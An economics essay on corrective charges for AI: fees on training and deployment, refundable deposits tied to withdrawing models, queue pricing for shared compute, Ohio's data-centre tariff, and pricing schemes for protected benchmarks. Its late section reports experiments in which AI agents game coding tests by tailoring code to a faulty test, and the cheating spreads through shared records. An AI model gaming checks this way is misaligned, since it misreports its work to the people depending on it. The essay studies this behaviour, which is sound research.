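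If a very capable model is dangerous just by existing, because it could escape human control, a training charge falls close to the cause of the risk. For harm that builds up through use, it has the same flaw as a launch fee, because the developer pays once and then has no further reason to withdraw the model, however long it runs. A training threshold is also easy to avoid. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a highly capable model below it: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand an existing one, or use more computing power when the model answers. A tax on all training would close some of these gaps, but Faivre and Cen warn that it would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs, which is often beneficial.

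Customer deployments are the closest match to satellites in orbit, but a regulator would have to distinguish thousands of products. A workable substitute would be to charge for each year a hosted model is available, at a rate that depends on how much people use it and for what. This would not work for weights that anyone can download.

### Withdrawing a model, or being unable to

Developers already retire hosted models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after release, and that requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, which gives developers some reason to retire them. A yearly charge would give them another.

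A developer can roll back a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

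Suppose that a model imposes an external cost of c = $2 million at the end of each year and that the interest rate is r = 5%. If the developer withdraws it after T years, the present value of the harm is

c × (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / r.

For three years this is about $5.4 million. If nobody can ever withdraw the model, it becomes c/r, or $40 million. A single release fee would therefore have to be about seven times higher for the published model than for one withdrawn after three years, even though both do the same harm each year they operate.

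The gap depends heavily on how the harm changes over time:

| Yearly harm, starting at $2 million | Withdrawn after three years | Never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 30% a year | $4.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Stays the same | $5.4 million | $40 million |
| Grows by 2% a year | $5.6 million | $67 million |

The top row may describe many models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach that counts only a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, a release that copies cheap and widely available abilities adds very little, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Old weights should also add less harm each year, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will probably choose a newer one. But people can keep finding new ways to modify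 an old model, so its harm could grow for a while. The safety report also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up, which matters if each publisher pays only for the increase from its own release.

Permanence alone therefore doesn't justify a fee seven times as high. Published weights also have benefits that the publisher isn't paid for. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model. Pigou's reasoning would support a subsidy for such benefits, and a regulator that counted only the harms would discourage too many releases.

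### A deposit that rewards withdrawal

A refundable deposit can work when it is uncertain whether a developer will withdraw its model. In the example, the developer deposits $40 million at release. The treasury keeps the interest of $2 million a year and returns the $40 million when the developer withdraws the model. If the developer withdraws it after three years, the refund is worth $34.6 million in today's money, so the developer has paid $5.4 million, exactly the harm done. If the developer never withdraws the model, the treasury keeps the deposit.

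The deposit matters most towards the end of a model's life. Suppose an old model still earns $1.5 million a year but does $2 million of harm a year. A developer that paid a flat release fee will keep it running. A developer that paid a $40 million deposit will shut it down, because it gets the deposit back and can earn $2 million a year by investing it elsewhere.

A yearly fee of $2 million would lead to the same decision without tying up so much money. The deposit is better only if the developer might stop paying, or if a hosted model might become impossible to recall. With a deposit, the government already holds the money if someone steals the weights in the second year and posts them online.

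*Understanding the Effect of Post Mission Disposal Bonds*, by Brownhall, Kaffine and colleagues, simulated a deposit that satellite operators get back with interest if they dispose of their satellites. Because of the interest, an operator that does so pays nothing in the end, so the deposit charges for leaving a derelict but not for years in orbit. Over 25 simulated years, a deposit of $100,000 per satellite reduced the number of derelicts by 10.7%, and deposits above $300,000 reduced it by up to 18.6%. An orbital-use fee reduced the number of objects but left the disposal rate at 65%. However, the simulation let the disposal rate depend on the deposit and not on the fee, which makes this comparison less informative. Later work, *Bonds Improve Post Mission Disposal Compliance*, found that deposits still helped when they covered only 20% of the market.

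When the FCC was considering deposits for satellites, Academic SmallSat Researchers (2020) urged it not to adopt them, especially for academic and experimental missions. A $40 million deposit would burden a university laboratory or a start-up far more than a large AI company, even if both were certain to get it back. The yearly fee avoids this problem for hosted models, but there is no similar option for published ones.

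Turyshev argues that a satellite fee's credibility depends partly on predictable refund rules. For AI, those rules would have to define when a model counts as withdrawn. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model and that others can request access. A sensible rule might refund part of the deposit when general access ends and require the developer to pay it again if access returns. Deleting published weights from a download page should earn no refund, because people who have already downloaded them can keep their copies.

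### A small fine-tune of another firm's model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. A firm that fine-tunes another firm's model should pay for the harm it adds, not for the whole model. For a customer-service chatbot, that charge may be close to zero.

The amount of training used to modify a model is a poor guide to the harm that may result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Under the AI Act, however, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but if a charge used it too, almost everyone who removes safeguards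 would pay nothing.

A line based on the type of modification has problems too. Under the AI Act's separate rule for high-risk AI systems, a firm that substantially modifies a system it uses can become the system's legal provider. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a firm could avoid this by steering the model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, even where the effect is the same.

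The government could also charge twice for the same harm, if the original publisher's $40 million includes the harm expected from other people's fine-tunes and the fine-tuners are charged for it too. To avoid this, the publisher's charge should leave out whatever the government can collect from identifiable fine-tuners. Since many fine-tuners are anonymous or abroad, the publisher would probably still pay most of the total.

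### Who should pay

Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. The taxpayer for a corrective charge should be whoever can reduce or end the risk, and that may be a different party for each model.

The developer of a hosted model should usually owe the charge, because it controls the safeguards and the retirement date. But Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude models, sets its own retirement dates. If Amazon keeps a model running after Anthropic has retired it, Amazon should owe the charge from then on. For published weights, release is the last decision anyone can enforce, so the publisher has to owe the charge at that point.

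A firm that builds a product on someone else's model should pay where its choices determine the harm. The same model can draft birthday messages in one product and medical advice in another, and a charge on the developer alone would treat the two alike. Users should pay only where the harm depends on how much they use a model, and few of them could estimate that harm. The company hosting the model could collect the charge even when someone else owes it. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), when a firm fine-tunes a model through its provider, the provider normally hosts the result and bills for the volume of use. The provider could add the charge to that bill.

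Whoever owes the charge can pass some of it on through higher prices. This is partly the purpose, since the price then reflects more of the risk the service imposes on other people. But Faivre and Cen point out that poorer users and small firms may end up bearing the burden, and making a different company legally responsible for paying the charge may not prevent that.

### Copies and updates

AI models are harder to count than satellites because developers often modify existing models and release the results as new ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. It found that models in the same family closely resemble each other. One of IBM's models had 146 derivatives on the site, so a flat fee per model would apply 147 times to that family, although many of its members may add no new risk. Developers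 also modify the derivatives, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on the site went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

Updates cause the opposite problem. A developer that owes a fee for each new model has an incentive to describe the next one as an update. European guidelines would allow this. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), they treat any later change by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If each update counted as a new release, the fee would discourage safety fixes, and OpenAI might have had to pay for restoring the old GPT-4o. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds no settled answer to how much change makes a new model.

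With a charge for time in operation, the regulator can largely leave this question open. The developer pays for every year that a line of models is available, and the regulator changes the rate when the risk changes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training data, design, tools or form of release, and the same events could trigger a new rate. For routine updates, the regulator could set one rate for a planned range of changes, much as the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device. The maker can then retrain the device's software within that plan without applying again, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes. For published weights, the regulator would have to set the charge before release and guess how others will use the model for years afterwards.

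## Shared computing and shared tests

For some resources that developers share, one user's effect on the others can mostly be calculated. Each job submitted to a busy computing cluster delays other people's jobs. On a test with secret questions, each developer who adjusts a model in response to its scores makes later scores slightly less trustworthy. The delay on a cluster ends when the queue clears, but damage to a test lasts, as orbital debris does, because nobody can make developers forget what they have learned.

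### The delay one more job causes

Suppose that a university lets its researchers use a machine for free and runs their jobs in order of arrival. The machine can finish μ = 10 jobs an hour on average, and λ jobs arrive each hour at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, where the lengths of the jobs also vary at random, the average time between submitting a job and getting the result is

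W = 1/(μ − λ).

With 8 arrivals an hour, this is half an hour. Arrivals and long jobs tend to bunch together, so with 9 it is an hour, even though the machine is still idle a tenth of the time.

Adding one arrival an hour raises W at a rate of 1/(μ − λ)². All λ of the other jobs that arrive each hour suffer this extra delay, so one more job costs other people

λ/(μ − λ)²

job-hours, where a job-hour is one job waiting for one hour. The person who submits the job notices only W.

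| Jobs arriving per hour | Average time to a result | Delay to others from one more job |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.2 job-hours |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 job-hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 job-hours |
| 9.6 | 2.5 hours | 60 job-hours |

Now suppose each result is worth $10 to the researcher and each hour of waiting costs $4. If the machine is free, researchers keep submitting jobs until the wait reaches 2.5 hours, which costs them the full $10. At that point, 9.6 jobs arrive each hour and the machine produces no net benefit, like the overfished sea. The best rate is 8 jobs an hour, where one more job costs its owner $2 in waiting and everyone else $8, for a total equal to the $10 it is worth. A charge of $8 per job reduces arrivals to 8 an hour, and the university collects $64 an hour that researchers previously lost to waiting.

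A manager who measured the harm when the queue was at its worst would find that each job imposed 60 job-hours of waiting, or $240, and a charge that high would empty the machine. (In the overcrowded orbit, the same mistake made the charge too low.) The manager can instead raise the charge in small steps and stop when it equals the harm measured at that moment. The cluster's logs record arrivals and waiting times, so the manager only has to estimate what an hour of waiting costs. Real clusters run many jobs at once, and large jobs delay others more than small ones, so a practical charge would depend on processor-hours and on how busy the machine was.

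### Who already charges for scarcity

A commercial cloud company already has a reason to limit this delay, because customers pay less for a slow machine. In the example, a researcher will pay at most $10 minus the cost of waiting. An owner who wants the largest income charges $8, attracts 8 jobs an hour and earns $64 an hour. This is Knight's argument about private owners. If the government added its own charge of $8, the owner would cut arrivals to about 5.5 an hour, and the machine's net benefit would fall from $64 to about $50 an hour. With more varied customers and little competition, the owner might charge too much, but a tax on computing would make that problem worse.

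A large AI developer that rents most of the available chips can still hurt universities by driving up rental prices. The chips' owners gain what the universities lose, so this is the same kind of loss as the gasworks suffered from electric light. A government may have other reasons to subsidise university computing, but it has no external cost to correct.

On free clusters, rules do the work of prices. Slurm, scheduling software that many universities use, can lower a group's priority according to how much computing the group has recently used. One of its formulas is

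priority factor = 2^(−U/S),

where U is the fraction of the cluster's recent work that belonged to the group, and S is the fraction the university granted it. A group that has used nothing gets a factor of 1. One that has used exactly its share gets 0.5, and one that has used double its share gets 0.25.

In effect, running jobs moves the group back in the queue. Unlike charging money, this doesn't let a rich department outbid a poor one. But unless administrators change the settings, an hour of computing counts the same at three in the morning as it does just before a conference deadline, so nobody gains by moving flexible work to a quiet time. The university could fix this without charging money by having the scheduler count busy hours at a higher rate, in proportion to the delay that one more job causes. In the table, that delay is 45 times as great at 9 arrivals an hour as at 5.

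### Ohio's charge for reserved power

Data centres share the electricity grid with other customers, and a utility in Ohio already charges them for a cost that might otherwise fall on those customers. According to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*, data centres in central Ohio used about 100 megawatts (MW) in 2020 and 600 MW in 2024. The utility, AEP Ohio, stopped signing contracts with new data centres in March 2023. By 2024 it had received enquiries about more than 30,000 MW of further demand. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, announced that it had ordered a special tariff, partly to protect other customers from paying for power lines that data centres might not fully use (PUCO, 2025).

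AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centres above 25 MW. Each must pay for most of the capacity it reserves, whether or not it uses the power. A data centre that reserves 200 MW pays for at least 170 MW a month, even if it uses only 50. Smaller ones pay for a smaller share, so one that reserves 50 MW pays for at least 36.25 MW. The initial contract runs for up to 12 years. A customer can leave early only after the first five years at full capacity, and must then pay three years of minimum charges. Unless a company has both a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also provide collateral worth half the minimum charges for the whole contract. This collateral serves the same purpose as the deposit on a published AI model.

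The tariff charges for reservations because they lead the utility to build, but it does little to save electricity. A data centre that has reserved 200 MW and is using 150 MW pays the same minimum demand charge if it cuts its use to 140 MW. As Faivre and Cen point out, a tax on electricity use encourages efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages companies to make their demand more predictable.

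The queue shrank sharply after the tariff took effect. AEP (2025) put it at 38,000 MW in September 2025, and projects totaling only 13,000 MW had paid for the formal study that begins the process. By February 2026, companies had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*. The utility says the tariff filtered out speculative projects as intended (Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026).

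I doubt that the tariff prevented 30,000 MW of real construction. The study costs at most $100,000, which is trivial for a large data centre, so many projects that dropped out before it were probably never serious. Critics quoted in WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* argue that the utility had overstated demand from the start. Still, a utility that knows which projects are real can avoid building lines for the others. The shrinking queue is good evidence that a financial commitment reveals which projects are serious, but it does little to show that 85% is the right minimum.

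Other customers have objected too. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that neither the utility nor the regulator produced any analysis to support the minimum charges. Its expert witness testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The data-centre industry objects to being singled out from other heavy users of electricity.

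The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff penalises large users with flexible demand. This objection is the most relevant to a corrective charge, because a data centre that can switch off during the few hours when the grid is busiest needs less new equipment and so has a lower marginal external cost. A charge based only on reserved capacity does not reflect this difference.

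The tariff also restricts trade in capacity. A data centre can ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another, but both must attest that no money has changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer. This stops speculators from reserving capacity to resell it, but it also leaves a smaller exit fee as the only reward for giving up capacity, however badly another company needs the capacity.

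In August 2026 the regulator went further, ordering that a data centre returning to the utility's default electricity supply give 180 days' notice and bear the full cost of the power bought for it (PUCO, 2026). The order protects households in part from a price effect, so it is more like redistribution than a correction.

### How repeated testing wears out a test

A held-out test set stays useful only while its scores predict how a model will do on new questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers. By luck, about half of the sets score slightly above 50%. The developer reverses all the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the sets on each question. The combined answers will score about 79% on the test, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

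Few developers cheat this openly, but one who keeps only the changes that raise the score is doing something similar by accident. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, give the example of the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict film ratings, where final test performance was significantly worse than leaderboard performance.

The damage depends on whether developers base each submission on earlier scores. If they choose all their submissions in advance, the number a test can score accurately grows exponentially with the test's size. If they adapt each submission to earlier scores, the method Woodworth and colleagues use can guarantee accurate scores only for a number that grows with roughly the square of the test's size. An organiser cannot tell which kind of submission it has received, and a rule against adapting is nearly impossible to enforce because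 developers can open extra accounts or share what they have learned. A flat fee per submission would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

### A price for each query

Woodworth and colleagues designed a pricing algorithm that avoids this difficulty by checking what each submission, or query, does to the data. It expresses prices as multiples of the cost of one new test question. The organiser chooses τ, the largest error it will accept in a reported score, and β, a limit on the chance that the guarantees fail. The following example uses τ = 0.05, or five percentage points, and β = 0.05.

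1. The organiser buys two separate samples of questions, S and T, with about 36,500 in each. The start-up cost is 36 ln(8/β)/τ², or about 73,000.
2. A developer submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its average score on each sample.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than τ/2, or 2.5 points, the algorithm reports the average on S plus a random number between −1.25 and 1.25 points. This noise makes it harder to learn about individual questions. The developer pays the low price, 96/(τ²i), where i counts all the queries that anyone has made so far. Here this is 38,400/i.
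4. If the averages differ by more than 2.5 points, the algorithm gives no score yet. It never reports averages on T, so a model that does much better on S than on T has probably adapted to what earlier scores revealed about S. The developer pays the high price, which is 6N minus the money the organiser has in hand, where N is the current size of each sample.
5. The money buys two new samples, each three times as large as the old ones. The algorithm tries the query again on the new samples, and the organiser can publish the old ones for anyone to train on.

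A reported score can be off by up to 2.5 points because of the permitted gap between the samples and by up to 1.25 because of the noise. Chance differences between T and the whole population of questions add, with high probability, at most another 1.25, which brings the total to the promised five points. The algorithm also replaces the samples once they have been used to answer a maximum number of queries, which is 569 in the first round of this example. By then, payments at the low price have covered the replacements, and nobody owes a high price.

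The low price falls from 38,400 for the first query to 384 for the hundredth. If the hundredth query exhausts the first pair of samples, the developer who submitted it must also pay about 20,400. If the next pair lasts until the thousandth query, the developer who exhausts it owes about 569,000, while the low price is then 38.

A developer who decides on all M queries in advance has at least a 95% chance of never paying a high price, in which case the total cost is at most 38,400 × (1 + ln M). If a developer adapts queries to the results of their own earlier ones, but not to anyone else's, the total cost grows roughly with the square root of M, so a hundred times as many queries cost about ten times as much. Woodworth and colleagues intend this difference, because they want developers to experiment on public data and use the protected test only for a final check.

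This is probably the closest anyone has come to working out an orbital-use fee for AI. It charges for a measurable kind of damage and spends the money on repairing it, without having to track who submitted what. But the price differs from the marginal external cost in several ways. The first developer pays 100 times as much as the hundredth for an equally harmless query, because the organiser needs the money early. In the first round, the low prices have raised enough by about the 170th query to pay for the next samples, so a developer who exhausts the data after that pays nothing extra. Whoever makes the last harmful query pays the entire high price, even if other people's earlier queries did most of the damage.

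That last problem could be serious for AI, because developers read each other's papers and copy the methods that scored well. The square-root limit does not cover a developer whose work depends on other people's results. Woodworth and colleagues offer a second algorithm that spreads the high price over a fixed number of failed checks, which limits what any one query can cost, but developers who do not adapt pay more. At one setting, their total cost grows with the cube of ln M instead of ln M, and the cost of adaptive queries grows in proportion to the number of those queries.

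### Buying new questions

The algorithm assumes that the organiser can always buy more questions of the same kind at a fixed price. That is plausible for film ratings or medical scans, which people keep producing, but much less so for tests of the most capable AI models.

One obstacle is the number of test tasks needed. The example above started with 73,000 questions, whereas PaperBench, which asks AI agents to reproduce machine-learning research, has 20 papers. The prices in the algorithm also leave out the cost of running the model. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one agent on PaperBench costs about $9,500, or $475 a paper. At that rate, a single query using 73,000 tasks would cost nearly $35 million. Woodworth and colleagues say their constants are pessimistic and that a tighter analysis could probably reduce them, but a practical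 version for agents would need samples thousands of times smaller.

A test can also become useless while its scores remain accurate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the best and fifth-best scores on each of 60 language model tests. They divided the gap between the two scores by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance, to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the scores are too close to tell the top models apart. A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, and they count 0.7 or above as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were saturated.

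Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions private. They found more consistent links with age and size. Older tests tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. Tests written by experts also seemed to saturate more slowly than others of a similar age.

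Adding questions of the same difficulty would not make a test useful again once every leading model can pass it. Developers should not be charged for a test's lost usefulness when their models have become good enough to answer everything. As Akhtar and colleagues note, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, in which case the test has served its purpose. A charge makes sense when developers have inflated their scores by adapting to a test, but the saturation index cannot distinguish inflated scores from real progress.

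Replacing a saturated test requires harder questions, which probably cost more. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the usefulness of one question as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z is how far developers have already seen or prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. As models improve, the useful questions become harder to write, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. If so, the fixed price in Woodworth and colleagues' algorithm would have to rise along with the models.

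Their evidence on pay comes from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35 to 50% more. This suggests that hard questions cost more, but a 50% premium is far from prohibitive, and hourly pay on one platform doesn't measure how many hours a good question takes. The shortage of specialists may mainly cause delays, since nobody can train a new one in a few months.

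Even if an evaluator never repeats a secret question, a developer can gradually learn which kinds of task the evaluator tends to test, then concentrate on those and neglect others that matter to the public. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that if the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and there are F possible tasks, the resulting loss is at most a fixed maximum times kt/(kt + F). With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed each round, this limit reaches half the maximum after 20 rounds. Testing fewer tasks per round slows this learning but makes each score noisier.

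Drawing new questions from the same distribution, as the pricing algorithm does, would not solve this problem. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep looking for kinds of task it has overlooked. A fee could pay for this search, but nobody knows beforehand how much searching a query will make necessary.

### The cost of running tests

Testing a model used to be cheap compared with training one. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. A single run of each test is a poor guide to reliability, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole comparison eight times would cost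 about $320,000.

Researchers have cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing the ranking of the models much. For tests of agents, they have managed a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face concludes that many academic groups, journalists and government institutes can no longer afford to check companies' results.

This expense is a private cost because whoever runs the test pays for it. The external effect is a benefit, since buyers, regulators and rival researchers can all use a published result without paying for it. Esposito and Zhang similarly argue that a company will invest too little in writing tests if it captures only part of their value to society. Pigou proposed a subsidy for the lamp that lights the street, and the same remedy applies here. Publishing complete records of each run would also help avoid duplicate spending,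 because several organisations often pay to run the same test on the same model.

A charge on testing would therefore be harmful if it led a developer to skip a safety test, though it is useful when a developer submits the fiftieth variant of a model to climb a leaderboard. One answer is to charge for repeated use of a protected test and subsidise the first use.

Developers also queue for skilled evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced models. If one institute can finish 10 evaluations a year and receives 8 requests, the earlier formula gives an average wait of six months, and each extra request adds a total of two years to other developers' waits. Leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a result that takes six months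 may describe a model that has already been replaced.

Demand will also grow from 2028, when Illinois will start requiring large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year. A fee could shorten the queue, but it would give the next place to whoever will pay most for a quick answer. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators now choose what to test partly by how risky a system is likely to be, which seems a better rule when they cannot test everything.

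### When the developer pays the evaluator

If developers pay for their own evaluations, they may get the results they want. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare today's market for AI evaluations with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could try another. An AI evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

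Kalkar and colleagues propose to keep the payment and remove the choice. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, according to the amount and complexity of the testing their systems need. A separate administrator would then choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not pick its own. (Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, some of which might benefit from such a fund.)

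Their precedents support parts of this plan. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992, and the government still decides which medicines to approve. Public companies must also fund the board that oversees their auditors. But they still hire their own auditors, so this second example shows that a compulsory levy can pay for supervision, not that an administrator can assign evaluators well.

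Brundage and colleagues take the conflict of interest just as seriously but are less sure of the remedy. They mention pooled funds, industry levies and payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence of how well they work.

They also describe a pressure on evaluators that a pooled fund would not remove. Developers take part in most evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may be refused access to the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes about publishing the findings soon followed. Removing this pressure would require a legal right of access as well as independent funding.

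The pricing algorithm for test data is less of a problem. The company being evaluated pays, but a fixed calculation sets the price, and the money goes towards new questions. An organiser who follows the rules gains nothing by passing or failing a particular model, although someone would have to check that the organiser follows them.

All of these charges depend on how much capacity a developer uses. Someone who submits 500 versions of a spelling checker, each adjusted in response to the previous score, could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars if a test question costs $1. A developer who submits the thousandth query, with a model that can help people design a biological weapon, would owe $38 even if the model got a perfect score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

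## Deployed systems that endanger one another

A satellite endangers others just by being in the same orbit. An AI system can usually harm another only if the two are more closely connected, for example through a shared code library, a message board or a common underlying model. When they are, a fault in one company's system can cause losses at another company.

The orbital-use fee works best if each new satellite adds a small and fairly stable amount of risk for the others. The risk added by a connected AI system can be close to zero or very large, depending on what else is connected.

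### Cheating that spreads through shared work

The most detailed evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

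Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and the team agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

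The first accepted cheat had by far the largest effect:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Rejecting cheats reduced copying by other agents but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated.

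Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying probably doesn't explain all of this cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The effect didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

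The harm also depends on which model reads the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found similarly wide differences in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained a small open-weight model until it cheated on coding tests, then gave five samples of its code to other models as reference material for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. But when GPT-5.5 had ten samples and had already failed a task once, it cheated in 25% of cases. A regulator could not have predicted any of these rates by examining only the cheating model.

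Vaid's experiments show clearly that one agent's conduct can change another's, since in most of them the agents differed only in what they saw. The experiments are much less useful for deciding how large a charge should be, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and nobody lost any money.

There is less evidence from outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents whose invalid proofs spread through a shared library because the platform automatically added every accepted proof. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another group in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread, but cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear, because the agents that found the others' messages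 were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Whose cost it is, and who can avoid it

If one company owns all the agents in a team, the cost of their cheating is not external, because the company pays for its own bad code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

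In the first setting, a corrective charge can help only if the harm reaches outsiders. In the second, the operator of the shared environment can exclude careless members or charge them, and has some reason to do so because customers will pay less for an unreliable platform. In the third, the open-access case, a government charge could help most, but faults are probably also hardest to trace.

Coase would also ask whether the victim could avoid the harm more cheaply than the party causing it, and AI agents often can. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts them passes them on. They found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and they describe the risk as "real but currently limited".

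Warnings worked less well in Vaid's teams once the shared record listed a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 20% for the same cheat without the label. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The operator of the shared record, rather than the developer of the cheating agent, can make that change. If a regulator charged developers for all the harm on a badly run platform, they might spend heavily to prevent losses that better tests would have prevented cheaply.

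### When one failure leads to others

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1 and the pool is large, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 5 failures at R = 0.8 and 10 at R = 0.9, and it grows without limit as R approaches 1. The first failure happens in the system that started the chain, so the remaining R/(1 − R) failures happen in other systems.

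Suppose that each failure costs $1 million and that a new system has a 1% chance each year of starting a chain:

| R | Failures per chain | Failures in other systems | Yearly charge on the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | $40,000 |
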